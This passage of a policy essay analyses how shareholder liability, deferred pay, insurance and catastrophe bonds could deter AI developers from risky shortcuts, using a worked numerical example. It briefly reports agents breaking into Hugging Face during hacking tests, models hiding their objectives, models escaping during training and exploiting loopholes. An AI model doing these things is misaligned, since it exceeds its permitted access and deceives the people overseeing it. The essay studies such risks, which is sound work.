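Even large companies sometimes fail to pay their victims in full. Johns-Manville, an asbestos producer, set up a $1.7 billion fund for victims, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. Bankruptcies also understate the problem. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, the victims may accept $2.5 billion to avoid a trial, and the company survives.

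In the running example, the rule would make a debt-free developer's shareholders prefer the careful plan, worth 100, as long as all of them could pay. But an investor beyond the reach of the courts could still get 109 from the fast plan, and so would outbid the others for the company and then choose that plan.

The law professor Joseph Grundfest made this objection in 1992, arguing that shares in dangerous companies would move to foreigners, to small investors not worth suing and to funds designed to have nothing to seize. Hansmann and Kraakman replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992) that courts could make the people behind such funds pay. They conceded that foreign investors are the hardest case, and proposed requiring that investors whom American courts can reach own perhaps 60% of the shares of each company in a hazardous industry, unless the company buys a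 great deal of insurance.

The 60% figure is arbitrary, but it would be enough in the example. The shareholders as a group prefer the careful plan if those who can pay own more than about 47% of the shares, since 47% of the missing 380 is about 180. This assumes that those who can pay also have a say in the decision.

Companies might also try to avoid liability by borrowing instead of selling shares. Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts treat convertible bonds as shares if a company used them for this purpose. A court might then have to decide whether a supplier such as Broadcom, which has reportedly agreed to buy convertible notes from Anthropic, counted as an Anthropic shareholder.

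Finally, the law has to settle which shareholders pay, because shares change hands. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first realised that large claims were very likely, whichever came first. If the company dissolved before then, its last shareholders would pay. This rule is practical, but a founder who chose the fast plan and sold all their shares a year before the accident would owe nothing.

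### Bankers who could lose more than their shares

Extended shareholder liability has precedents in the United States. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable, without limit, for their share of a company's debts. Federal law and most states imposed double liability on bank shareholders until the 1930s, so the owners of a failed bank could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. Hansmann and Kraakman take these precedents as evidence that such rules are workable, but they acknowledge that shareholders at the time rarely faced claims from accident victims.

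The economist Richard Grossman compared states with and without double liability and found that double liability generally restrained risk-taking by banks, though not during widespread financial crises. States chose their own rules, so other differences between them could explain part of this result.

Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, comparing those who married before and after new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to later marriages, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among bankers with rich wives, which makes it harder to attribute to the bankers' age or generation.

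These bankers were guarding against the failure of their own bank, which was fairly common. A penalty for a rare accident has to be much larger to deter as well. If the shareholders of the debt-free developer had paid in 100, double liability would still leave the fast plan worth 104 to them. Triple liability, which some American states once imposed on companies, would reduce that to 99 and make the careful plan better for them. If the developer had borrowed 80 and raised only 20 from shareholders, double liability would put only another 20 of the shareholders' money at stake.

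### Who could pay, and who decides

At the leading AI developers, most of the shareholders who could pay a large assessment do not control the company. Suppose an accident at Anthropic left $1 trillion of damage unpaid, and shareholders had to cover it in proportion to their stakes. Each of the seven founders owns about 1.4% of the company and would owe about $14 billion, just as their shares became worthless. Google and Amazon could pay far more, but their Class N shares carry almost no votes.

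OpenAI has a similar mismatch. Based on the stakes announced in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation would owe $260 billion for the same accident and Microsoft would owe $270 billion. Microsoft could pay a large part of its share, but the Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, has nearly all of its wealth in OpenAI.

Unlimited liability would still put some pressure on the people in control. Google and Amazon would have strong reason to demand safety commitments before investing again, even though they also profit from selling computing power. The share price would fall if investors suspected the company was following the fast plan, which would make it more expensive for founders to raise money. But a founder who cared more about winning the race than about the share price could ignore these pressures until the company ran out of money.

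The rule would be hardest on ordinary employees. An employee with $5 million of shares in a developer worth $1.5 trillion would lose them all and then owe about $3.3 million. Few could pay, and many would ask for cash wages instead of shares. They would then gain less from the fast plan, so some might be more willing to object to it.

Glynn's *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* argues that the law should consider making top corporate officers, rather than all shareholders, liable for the harm their companies do. No officer could pay for a catastrophe, so this would do little to compensate victims. It could still deter officers, because the penalty only has to outweigh what they personally gain from moving fast.

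### Paying managers like lenders

Companies can put managers' money at stake by paying them later. A pension or deferred bonus that the company has promised but not set money aside for is a debt to the manager, which economists call inside debt. The manager may lose most of it if the company fails.

Suppose the developer owes 80 and its chief executive owns 5% of the shares. The fast plan raises the value of those shares by 2. If 4 of the 80 is deferred pay owed to the chief executive, they lose 1.5 of it on average under the fast plan, so they still gain 0.5 overall. If the deferred pay is 6, they lose 2.25 on average and prefer the careful plan. A penalty that applied only after accidents would have to be more than 40 to have the same effect. A much smaller amount of deferred pay is enough because the chief executive loses three-quarters of it whenever the fast plan doesn't succeed, whether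 or not there is an accident.

The main weakness of deferred pay is that it discourages commercial failure rather than harm to outsiders. If a dangerous plan is almost certain to make money, it puts very little of the managers' deferred pay at risk. Shareholders also have no reason to offer deferred pay when the fast plan gains them 40, and would rather give the chief executive more shares.

The evidence from banks is encouraging but not conclusive. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt (pensions and deferred pay) relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the financial crisis that followed. But the inside debt may not have caused this, because cautious people may prefer pensions to shares, or safer banks may offer larger pensions.

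AI founders hold their fortunes in shares rather than pensions, but they could exchange some shares for a deferred stake. Suppose a founder of the debt-free developer has shares worth 10 under the careful plan. If the founder keeps all of them, switching to the fast plan gains them 0.9. If they instead sell shares worth 6.5 and put the cash into an account that they lose if there is an accident, the fast plan gains them about 0.32 on their remaining shares but reduces the expected value of the account by slightly more, so they choose the careful plan.

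This scheme doesn't require the founder to have any other wealth, so it is more realistic than a bill for billions of dollars. But borrowing undermines it. If the developer owed 80, the founder would have to put about 98% of the 10 into the account.

The account would have to stay locked for years after the founder left, since a model might cause harm long after its release. The law would also have to stop anyone from reimbursing or insuring the founder's losses. Shavell points out that the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties.

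### Clawback after an AI accident

A company can also take back pay that executives have already received, which is known as clawback. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of errors in the accounts. An AI accident wouldn't trigger that requirement unless it also led the company to correct its accounts. It is unclear whether any frontier developer's filed pay plan allows clawback after an AI incident.

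A useful clause would need an independent verifier, as a safety trigger on a bond would, because directors might be reluctant to punish a founder who can remove them. It would also have to cover shares that executives receive just for staying at the company, as well as bonuses tied to profits. Withholding pay is more reliable than recovering it, since an executive may have spent the money or moved it out of reach.

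## Liability insurance for AI developers

With posted bonds and deferred pay, a developer or its managers can lose only money they already have. Liability insurance avoids this limit because the insurer promises to pay victims a large sum after an accident, in return for a much smaller yearly premium from the developer. If the premium depends on how dangerous the developer's plans are, the developer pays for a risky plan before it knows whether the plan will cause an accident.

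### How insurers deal with hidden risks

Insurers face the same two information problems as investors. They don't know how dangerous a developer is when they sell it a policy, and they can't see everything it does afterwards. Policy terms can reduce both problems.

An insurer that can't tell careful developers from reckless ones has to charge them all the same premium. Suppose that half the developers follow the careful plan in the running example and half follow the fast plan, and that the insurer charges just enough to cover its expected claims. Expected claims under full accident cover are zero for a careful developer and 20 for a fast one, so the insurer charges everyone 10. Careful developers then pay 10 for cover they never need. If they drop out, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market, the premium rises to 20 for those that remain.

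Those developers wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily either, since 19 of the 20 would pay for losses that now fall on victims.

A deductible gives the developer a reason to avoid accidents, but the developer can't pay more than it has left after an accident. If the premium is the same for both plans, shareholders prefer the careful plan only if the deductible is more than 200, and the developer has only 20.

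Policies also contain exclusions, which are causes or kinds of loss that the insurer won't pay for. An insurer might exclude accidents that happen because the developer skipped its safety tests. Trout lists refusing such claims among insurers' tools against moral hazard. A refused claim is a serious threat to a company with a lot to lose, but it has little effect on a judgment-proof one. The developer in the example would lose its last 20, just as it would without insurance, and the victims would get nothing from the insurer.

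Audits are more promising because they can happen before the accident. Suppose the insurer offers full cover and charges 20 if an audit detects the fast plan and nothing otherwise. Shareholders gain 10 from the fast plan, so they prefer the careful one if the audit detects the fast plan more than half the time. But an audit in January reveals little about a model that the developer trains in June, so the insurer would need the right to inspect again before each large training run or release.

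### How much cover changes the choice of plan

The table shows how different policies affect a developer with no debt. The limit is the most the insurer will pay above the deductible. Shareholders pay the premium at the start. Where the insurer can't tell the plans apart, half of developers follow each plan.

| Policy | Premium, careful plan | Premium, fast plan | Shareholders' gain from the fast plan |
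|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Full cover, one price | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit of 380, deductible of 20, one price | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Limit of 100, deductible of 20, risk-priced | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Limit of 180, deductible of 20, risk-priced | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Limit of 380, deductible of 20, risk-priced | 0 | 19 | −10 |

Full cover at a flat premium makes the fast plan slightly more attractive. A risk-priced premium makes the careful plan better once the policy limit passes 180. A smaller risk-priced policy favors the careful plan a little, but not enough to change the decision.

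The insurer also has to estimate the danger reasonably well. Under full cover, shareholders prefer the careful plan only if the premium for the fast plan is more than 10. An insurer that estimated the chance of an accident at 2% instead of 5% would charge 8, and the fast plan would still be worth 2 more to shareholders than the careful one.

That kind of mistake could become more likely as models improve. Anthropic warns that its models have got better at hiding their objectives and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). An insurer would usually know less than the developer.

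Borrowing makes insurance less effective at limiting risk-taking, just as it does with full liability. If the developer owes 80, its shareholders are still 20 better off with the fast plan, even when the developer pays a correctly priced premium for full cover, because the premium reflects the victims' losses but not the lenders'.

### When insurers make their clients safer

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether insurance reduces harm overall, since it can make clients less worried about accidents. Trout proposes a way to settle the question case by case. His method first identifies what is already pushing firms towards too little care. It then considers whether the insurer has the means and the motive to correct this enough to outweigh the carelessness that the insurance itself causes.

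Being judgment-proof is the usual example of such a push, but Trout thinks others matter more in frontier AI, including overconfidence. Suppose the developer in the example has no debt and plenty of cash, so it would have to compensate victims in full, but its founder believes the fast plan has only a 0.5% chance of an accident. The founder expects to pay 0.005 × 400 = 2 in damages, so the fast plan looks better by 8. An insurer that knows the chance is 5% would charge 20, making the careful plan look better by 10. A compulsory premium can therefore correct the founder's mistake about the odds before an accident, which full liability can't do.

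Developers may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results. Suppose three developers follow the fast plan, and research that costs 6 would cut each one's chance of an accident by one percentage point, saving 4 in expected harm per developer. No developer would pay 6 to save 4, even if it were fully liable, but an insurer that covered all three would save 12.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers already push developers to fix frequent failures such as invented facts, but a developer gains little advantage by preventing an accident that will probably never happen. As evidence that developers neglect these risks, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get higher priority. This evidence supports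 the claim of neglect but doesn't show that insurers could correct it.

The historical record is better evidence of what insurers can do. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several examples. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of American building law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. But fires and car crashes are common, so insurers could learn from thousands of claims which precautions worked, and they could not do the same for AI catastrophes.

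CSIS also describes how much power insurers have over businesses that can't operate without insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell steeply. Refusing to insure a reckless AI developer would have far less effect today, because a frontier developer can train and release models without insurance against catastrophes, and the developer in the example would prefer to save the premium.

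### What cyber insurance suggests

Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that cut prices to win customers, failed to coordinate, or rewarded clients for superficial compliance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply this criticism to AI in a 2025 paper. They draw on the history of cyber insurance and conclude that liability and insurance will do much less for AI safety than their supporters hope.

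CSIS partly supports both sides. It reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what clients told it, so insurers could price risk but not limit it. Yet it argues that insurers' requirements largely determined what companies did about cybersecurity, because Congress passed so few general rules. Both could be true if insurers spread basic precautions through questionnaires but seldom checked the answers. Such questionnaires would be of limited use for AI, since a developer on the fast plan could answer most of them as a careful one would.

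Insurers may have more reason to inspect frontier AI developers than the comparison with cyber insurance suggests. A cyber insurer has many thousands of clients and a small stake in each. If it covers a client for up to $5 million, cutting the yearly chance of a full claim by 0.1 percentage points saves it $5,000 a year on average, which won't pay for much of an inspection. The same improvement at a frontier developer with $20 billion of cover would save an average of $20 million a year, enough to keep a team of engineers at the developer permanently. The insurer would also have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect.

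In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic. Cyber insurers see claims every week and can use them to correct their prices. An insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for ten years without learning whether its prices were right, and a competitor that charged half as much would look equally sound until the first accident.

### A narrow compulsory policy

Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate that would make developers buy a small amount of cover for all risks from any insurer. It would mostly apply to ordinary accidents, where the market already works fairly well, and would leave catastrophes uninsured. Trout prefers a mandate that would cover only catastrophes, with a high limit, and would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders).

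A single insurer couldn't lose clients to a competitor with lower standards, and it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. But it could also overcharge, or refuse to cover a developer it disliked, so a regulator would have to supervise it. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain a lot of business from such a mandate. That doesn't weaken the reasoning, but it could bias Trout's judgment of how well insurers could price the risk.

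The mandate would also ban pure captives. A captive is an insurance company owned by its client, and a pure captive insures nobody else. Suppose the developer in the example set up a captive with 20 and bought no other insurance. An accident would then cost shareholders the captive's 20 as well as the firm's last 20, so the fast plan would still be ahead by 8. The captive would need more than 180 to change the decision, the same amount a posted bond would need. It would also be unlikely to insist on an audit that its owner didn't want.

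Gabriel Weil also favours insurance but, according to Trout, would have it pay only after an accident had used up all the company's assets. This makes the developer bear as much of the loss as possible. Trout is less sure of this approach, because the fear of insolvency can itself lead a company to take bad risks, and a smaller deductible would reduce that fear.

For risks too large to insure, Weil would add the punitive damages described earlier, which would also reduce the amount of insurance a developer needs. Suppose the fast plan has a 20% chance of causing a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Damages of 100 for each such accident would make the developer responsible for the full expected harm of 20. A policy with a limit of 100 could cover those damages, while insuring the catastrophe itself would take a limit of 400. But some American states forbid insurance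 against punitive damages, and without insurance the developer in the example couldn't pay them after a failure.

### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Trout tested which developers are judgment-proof by asking whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. That amount is roughly the most cover any company can assemble from commercial insurers. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions.

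Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because their assets were mostly software and staff who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Either might have survived by raising more money, if its investors had stayed calm.

Anthropic would now pass this test easily.

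| Anthropic | Trout's figures, mid-2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annualised revenue | about $2 billion | about $67 billion |
| Valuation | about $60 billion | up to $1.4 trillion |
| $20 billion as a share of valuation | 33% | 1.4% |

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. A $20 billion bill would take about a sixth of either amount. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. The share offering Anthropic launched in November would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

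Most of this money is already committed, however. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. Its customers have made no similar commitment, since 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales that depend on how much they use its models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A liability of $100 billion would leave Anthropic with perhaps $20 billion to $30 billion in cash, just as an accident was driving customers away.

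Anthropic would then have to ask investors for more money, and their opinion of AI companies can change quickly even without an accident. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Two weeks later, as AI shares fell, the company set a price range that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Cash is therefore a much better guide than valuation to how much victims could collect.

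OpenAI's position is less clear. Its valuation nearly tripled between March 2025 and May 2026, but it was making heavy losses at the start of 2026. It could probably pay $20 billion if investors kept supporting it. Trout reached much the same conclusion in 2025.

These figures support Trout's view that a $20 billion policy would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem at the largest developers. Those developers can already pay that much, and neither they nor their insurers could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

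The running example also suggests that insurers cannot provide a high enough limit. Its developer is worth 100 under the careful plan and needs a limit above 180. On that scale, $20 billion of cover for a company worth $1.4 trillion is a limit of about 1.4. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital that absorbs unexpected losses. Even if they committed all of it to one developer, the limit would be only about 79.

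But the example assumes that the fast plan adds a tenth to the company's value, and many real shortcuts are worth far less. If a shortcut added five percentage points to the yearly chance of a $20 billion claim, a risk-priced premium would rise by $1 billion. That is about four weeks of lost sales at the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's training delay. So the premium might well persuade a developer to finish a month of safety tests, but it wouldn't persuade one to give up a lead its owners valued at $100 billion. For decisions of that size, the insurer's power to inspect and refuse cover would matter more than its prices, and that power depends on a mandate.

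### What insurers sell in 2026

Trout describes three kinds of liability insurance that AI developers already buy. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a coding agent introduced a bug into a client's software. Commercial general liability insurance might pay if an AI system in a physical product injured someone. Some cyber policies might pay if an agent made a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI, but insurance brokers generally expect them to cover the small accidents that have happened so far, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear.

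Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which could cause catastrophes. These policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single error. Under a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays no more than $5 million in total, even if one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits.

Insurers are now also withdrawing from some of the smaller risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such filings. Approval permits an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it, so many existing policies still cover AI. CSIS thinks exclusions could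 become normal in the next round of renewals.

A few specialists are moving in the other direction.

- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.
- Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, which it evaluated itself.
- Beazley's underwriters ask detailed questions about how clients govern their AI before they offer cover.

These policies reward precautions, as supporters of regulation by insurance hope, and Munich Re does the kind of evaluation that most cyber insurers never did. But their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per client, and they mainly protect companies that use AI. An insurer that tests a mortgage tool learns very little about whether a frontier model might escape during training.

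CSIS explains the general reluctance with nine criteria for an insurable risk, which insurers have used for more than 40 years. A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, found that generative AI fails three of them outright. Nobody knows the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Insurers also worry that one flaw in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. They normally pay claims with the premiums of clients who have no accident, but that doesn't work if all their clients have the same accident.

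To give insurers better information, CSIS proposes creating a federal database of AI incidents and licensing independent organisations to check companies' safeguards. Both would help with common accidents, but the licensed inspectors seem more valuable for catastrophes, since the database will contain few examples as long as catastrophes remain rare.

CSIS worries mainly that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption, arguing that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. This is plausible for a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance, but it doesn't describe the frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, or 1.5% of the liability in Trout's test, and it continues to release models. If exclusions make business customers more cautious, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent accidents that hurt those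 customers. Outsiders would benefit only where the same precautions also protect them.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic acknowledges some of these gaps in its prospectus, warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also thinks insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

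Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is stronger evidence, because its insurance didn't cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement was at least 30 times the limit of the specialist policies that CSIS describes, and the case involved no physical injuries.

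Anthropic has also taken on some liability by contract. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators make the company responsible, without any cap, for certain third-party claims. This could benefit outsiders, because an evaluator with little money might otherwise refuse to test a dangerous model for fear of a ruinous lawsuit.

Other contracts shift liability away from AI companies. CSIS notes that these companies cap what they owe their business customers, who bear the rest of the loss or pass it on to consumers. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns that courts may not enforce such caps. Even if courts do, the caps bind only the people who signed the contract, so a stranger harmed by an AI agent could still sue for the full loss.

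### What the law makes developers pay for

A liability insurer pays only what the developer legally owes, so its premium reflects the harm for which courts will hold the developer liable. This may be much less than all the harm the developer causes.

Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the developer took too little care. If they could prove this after only half of the accidents on the fast plan, the correct premium for full cover would fall from 20 to 10, and shareholders would be indifferent between the plans. Strict liability makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless, which would bring the premium back to 20. Because even a careful developer pays for its accidents, it also has to consider how many risky systems to deploy, as well as how carefully to run each one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that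 would impose strict liability.

Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm people other than customers. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not the businesses that use its models. One insurer could then cover the whole loss, and the developer couldn't pass it on to a customer with less control over the model's safety. Trout would also cap the liability, which makes insurance easier to buy. But in the example, any cap below 200 would leave the fast plan ahead even if the developer were fully insured.

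Strict liability wouldn't help victims who can't show which developer caused their loss. If agents from several companies together set off a financial crash, Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold any one developer responsible under current law, so liability premiums wouldn't rise to reflect that risk even if insurers understood it well.

A California lawsuit may clarify what developers owe under existing law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The incident closely resembles Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing.

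If California wins penalties, OpenAI may have to pay them itself, since the law forbids insurance against some civil penalties. That would preserve the deterrent for a company that can afford to pay. A judgment could also show insurers which safeguards a court considers adequate for this kind of test. Insurers could then require those safeguards in their policies, and an auditor could check for them before the next test.

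## Catastrophe bonds for AI accidents

Insurers can promise only as much as their capital will support, so they pass some of their largest risks on to other investors. They can do this by sponsoring a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. The rating agency KBRA puts the amount outstanding at more than $61 billion, and Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) counts a record $11.3 billion of new issues in a single quarter.

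### How the money moves

Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of cover against a Florida hurricane for three years. A special-purpose vehicle sells $100 million of bonds and puts the proceeds into safe, short-term assets, which serve as collateral. The insurer, known as the sponsor, pays the vehicle 8% a year. The vehicle passes this coupon on to investors along with the interest on the collateral. If no hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, investors get their $100 million back after three years. If one does, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors lose that amount.

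Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money at the start, so their ability to pay is not in doubt. This is an advantage for AI accidents, because the firm at fault may have little money left. But every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of collateral, whereas an insurer can back many policies with the same capital. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, say the expense of this collateral is why catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

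Investors compare the coupon with the expected loss, the share of their money they lose in an average year. If the expected loss on the hurricane bond is 2%, its 8% coupon gives a multiple (coupon divided by expected loss) of 4. Investors want a coupon higher than the expected loss because they could lose everything at once and because the estimate may be wrong.

### Reti and Weil's proposal

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking the risk. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%.

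They think a large developer might pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would pay $50 million in total, which would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral if annual payments equal 10% to 14% of the collateral. They think that with legal mandates and more confident investors, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Nobody has the data to check the 2% expected loss. If investors thought it was 4% and wanted the same multiple, $50 million a year would buy half as much cover.

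To make developers safer, the proposal adds a surcharge to the base rate each would pay. The surcharge would rise or fall with the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. Reti and Weil suggest building the index from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and give outside auditors access. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers, which published the proposal. The company could gain a lot of business if investors needed such an index.

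### What the surcharge has to do

A coupon fixed in advance, like a flat insurance premium, does not restrain the developer in the running example, because its shareholders are still 9 better off with the fast plan. Catastrophe bonds usually last about three years, so a developer would have plenty of time to change plans after the sale.

Now suppose the coupon depends on the plan. The fast plan has a 5% chance of an accident, so cover of L has an expected loss of 0.05L. If investors charge six times that, the middle of Reti and Weil's range, the coupon is 0.3L for the fast plan and nothing for the careful one. Shareholders prefer the careful plan if 0.3L is more than 9, so cover of just over 30 is enough. (If the developer owes 80, it takes about 133.)

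Correctly priced insurance needs a limit of more than 180 to create the same incentive. The bond needs only a sixth as much because investors charge six times the expected loss. As the market matures and this multiple falls, the incentive weakens. At a multiple of 3, roughly what property bonds pay, the developer would need cover of 60.

All of this depends on the index distinguishing between the two plans. Suppose half of developers follow each plan, and the index is equally likely to classify either kind of developer correctly. Investors then charge six times the expected loss implied by each rating.

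| How often the index is right | Coupon if rated dangerous | Coupon if rated safe | Cover needed to deter the fast plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| 90% | 27% | 3% | 47 |
| 80% | 24% | 6% | 83 |
| 60% | 18% | 12% | 750 |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | No amount is enough |

Rating errors do damage by giving some reckless developers a good rating and by making investors give less weight to ratings in general. If the index were right 60% of the time, the cover needed would exceed what the accident could cost. Even if the index were right 80% of the time, a careful developer with cover of 83 would pay about 8 a year on average, so it would have good reason to lobby against the scheme.

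As with liability insurance, the law would probably have to require these bonds. Reti and Weil think developers might want protection from lawsuits even without a mandate, which is plausible for a company with a lot to lose.

### Letting developers write the trigger

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini proposed a similar instrument, AI risk bonds, in 2026. The bonds are meant to cover misbehaviour by current systems, such as a model exploiting a loophole in its instructions, rather than extreme catastrophes. Each developer would define the event that releases the collateral, which would go straight to victims, and auditors would rate the developer. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation to limit conflicts of interest.

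They support the idea with a small model. An investor can put a dollar into a safe asset that returns r, or into a bond that returns R unless the AI system does enough harm to set off the trigger, in which case the investor gets nothing. Let p be the chance of that, as investors see it, and let a measure how much they dislike risk. Investors are willing to hold both assets when

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)).

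For example, suppose a is 1 and the safe asset pays 4%, so r is 1.04. The bond then has to pay about 8% if p is 2%, and about 14% if p is 5%. If p is above about 35%, investors won't buy the bond at any rate. A developer can lower p by making its system less harmful on average. It can also lower p by making the effects easier to predict, as long as investors expect the average effect to be better than the trigger level.

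In the model, investors charge less for systems they believe are safer. The developer never chooses between plans, so the model doesn't establish that the saving is large enough to change what a developer does. And because the discount depends on investors' beliefs, a developer that only looks safer gets it too.

The more serious problem is how to define the trigger. Papyshev and colleagues argue that a regulator's list of payout events would soon be out of date, and that investors would demand a higher return for vague or narrow definitions. Investors do dislike vagueness, but a narrow trigger makes them less likely to lose their money, which in the model lowers the return they ask for. A developer could therefore get cheap funding by defining an accident that will almost never happen. Victims would want a broad trigger, but they aren't buying the bonds. The developer's incentive to choose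 a narrow trigger seems to me a strong reason for a regulator to set at least a minimum definition.

### Court awards, measured events and industry losses

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger and expect early bonds to try several.

| What releases the money | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on the developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Slow, possibly years | High, if victims can prove their case | The developer has less reason to limit claims that investors will pay |
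| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Fast | Poor if the event is a weak sign of harm | The developer has reason to avoid the event, or to hide it |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Depends on how fast insurers count claims | Good for the total, with no need to decide which developer was at fault | Rivals share the cost of one developer's recklessness |

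The sharing in the last row weakens deterrence. If five developers split the coupon equally, one that switched to the fast plan would pay only a fifth of the increase, so deterring it would take cover of 150 instead of 30. Reti and Weil suggest that the risk index could correct this by charging the reckless developer more.

They also suggest combining triggers, so that a measured event moves the collateral into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. This would stop the bond from maturing before the case ended, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

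The most common design among existing catastrophe bonds has an indemnity trigger, which pays according to the sponsor's own losses and so resembles a court award. According to the OECD, this leaves the sponsor with no basis risk, the risk that the payout doesn't match the loss, but verifying losses takes a long time. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) adds that investors can't see into the sponsor's portfolio, which creates moral hazard. Investors therefore tend to prefer triggers based on measured events, while sponsors tend to prefer indemnity triggers, according to *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026).

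Götze and Gürtler (2020), in *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, tested for moral hazard among American insurers by comparing how much sponsors of indemnity bonds and other insurers spent on defending claims and containing their cost. They found signs of moral hazard before a catastrophe but not after one, and less of it when sponsors kept part of the loss. Most earlier studies had found that bond prices did not reflect moral hazard. Götze and Gürtler suggest that this risk is hard to price because it varies with the insurer's size and market share.

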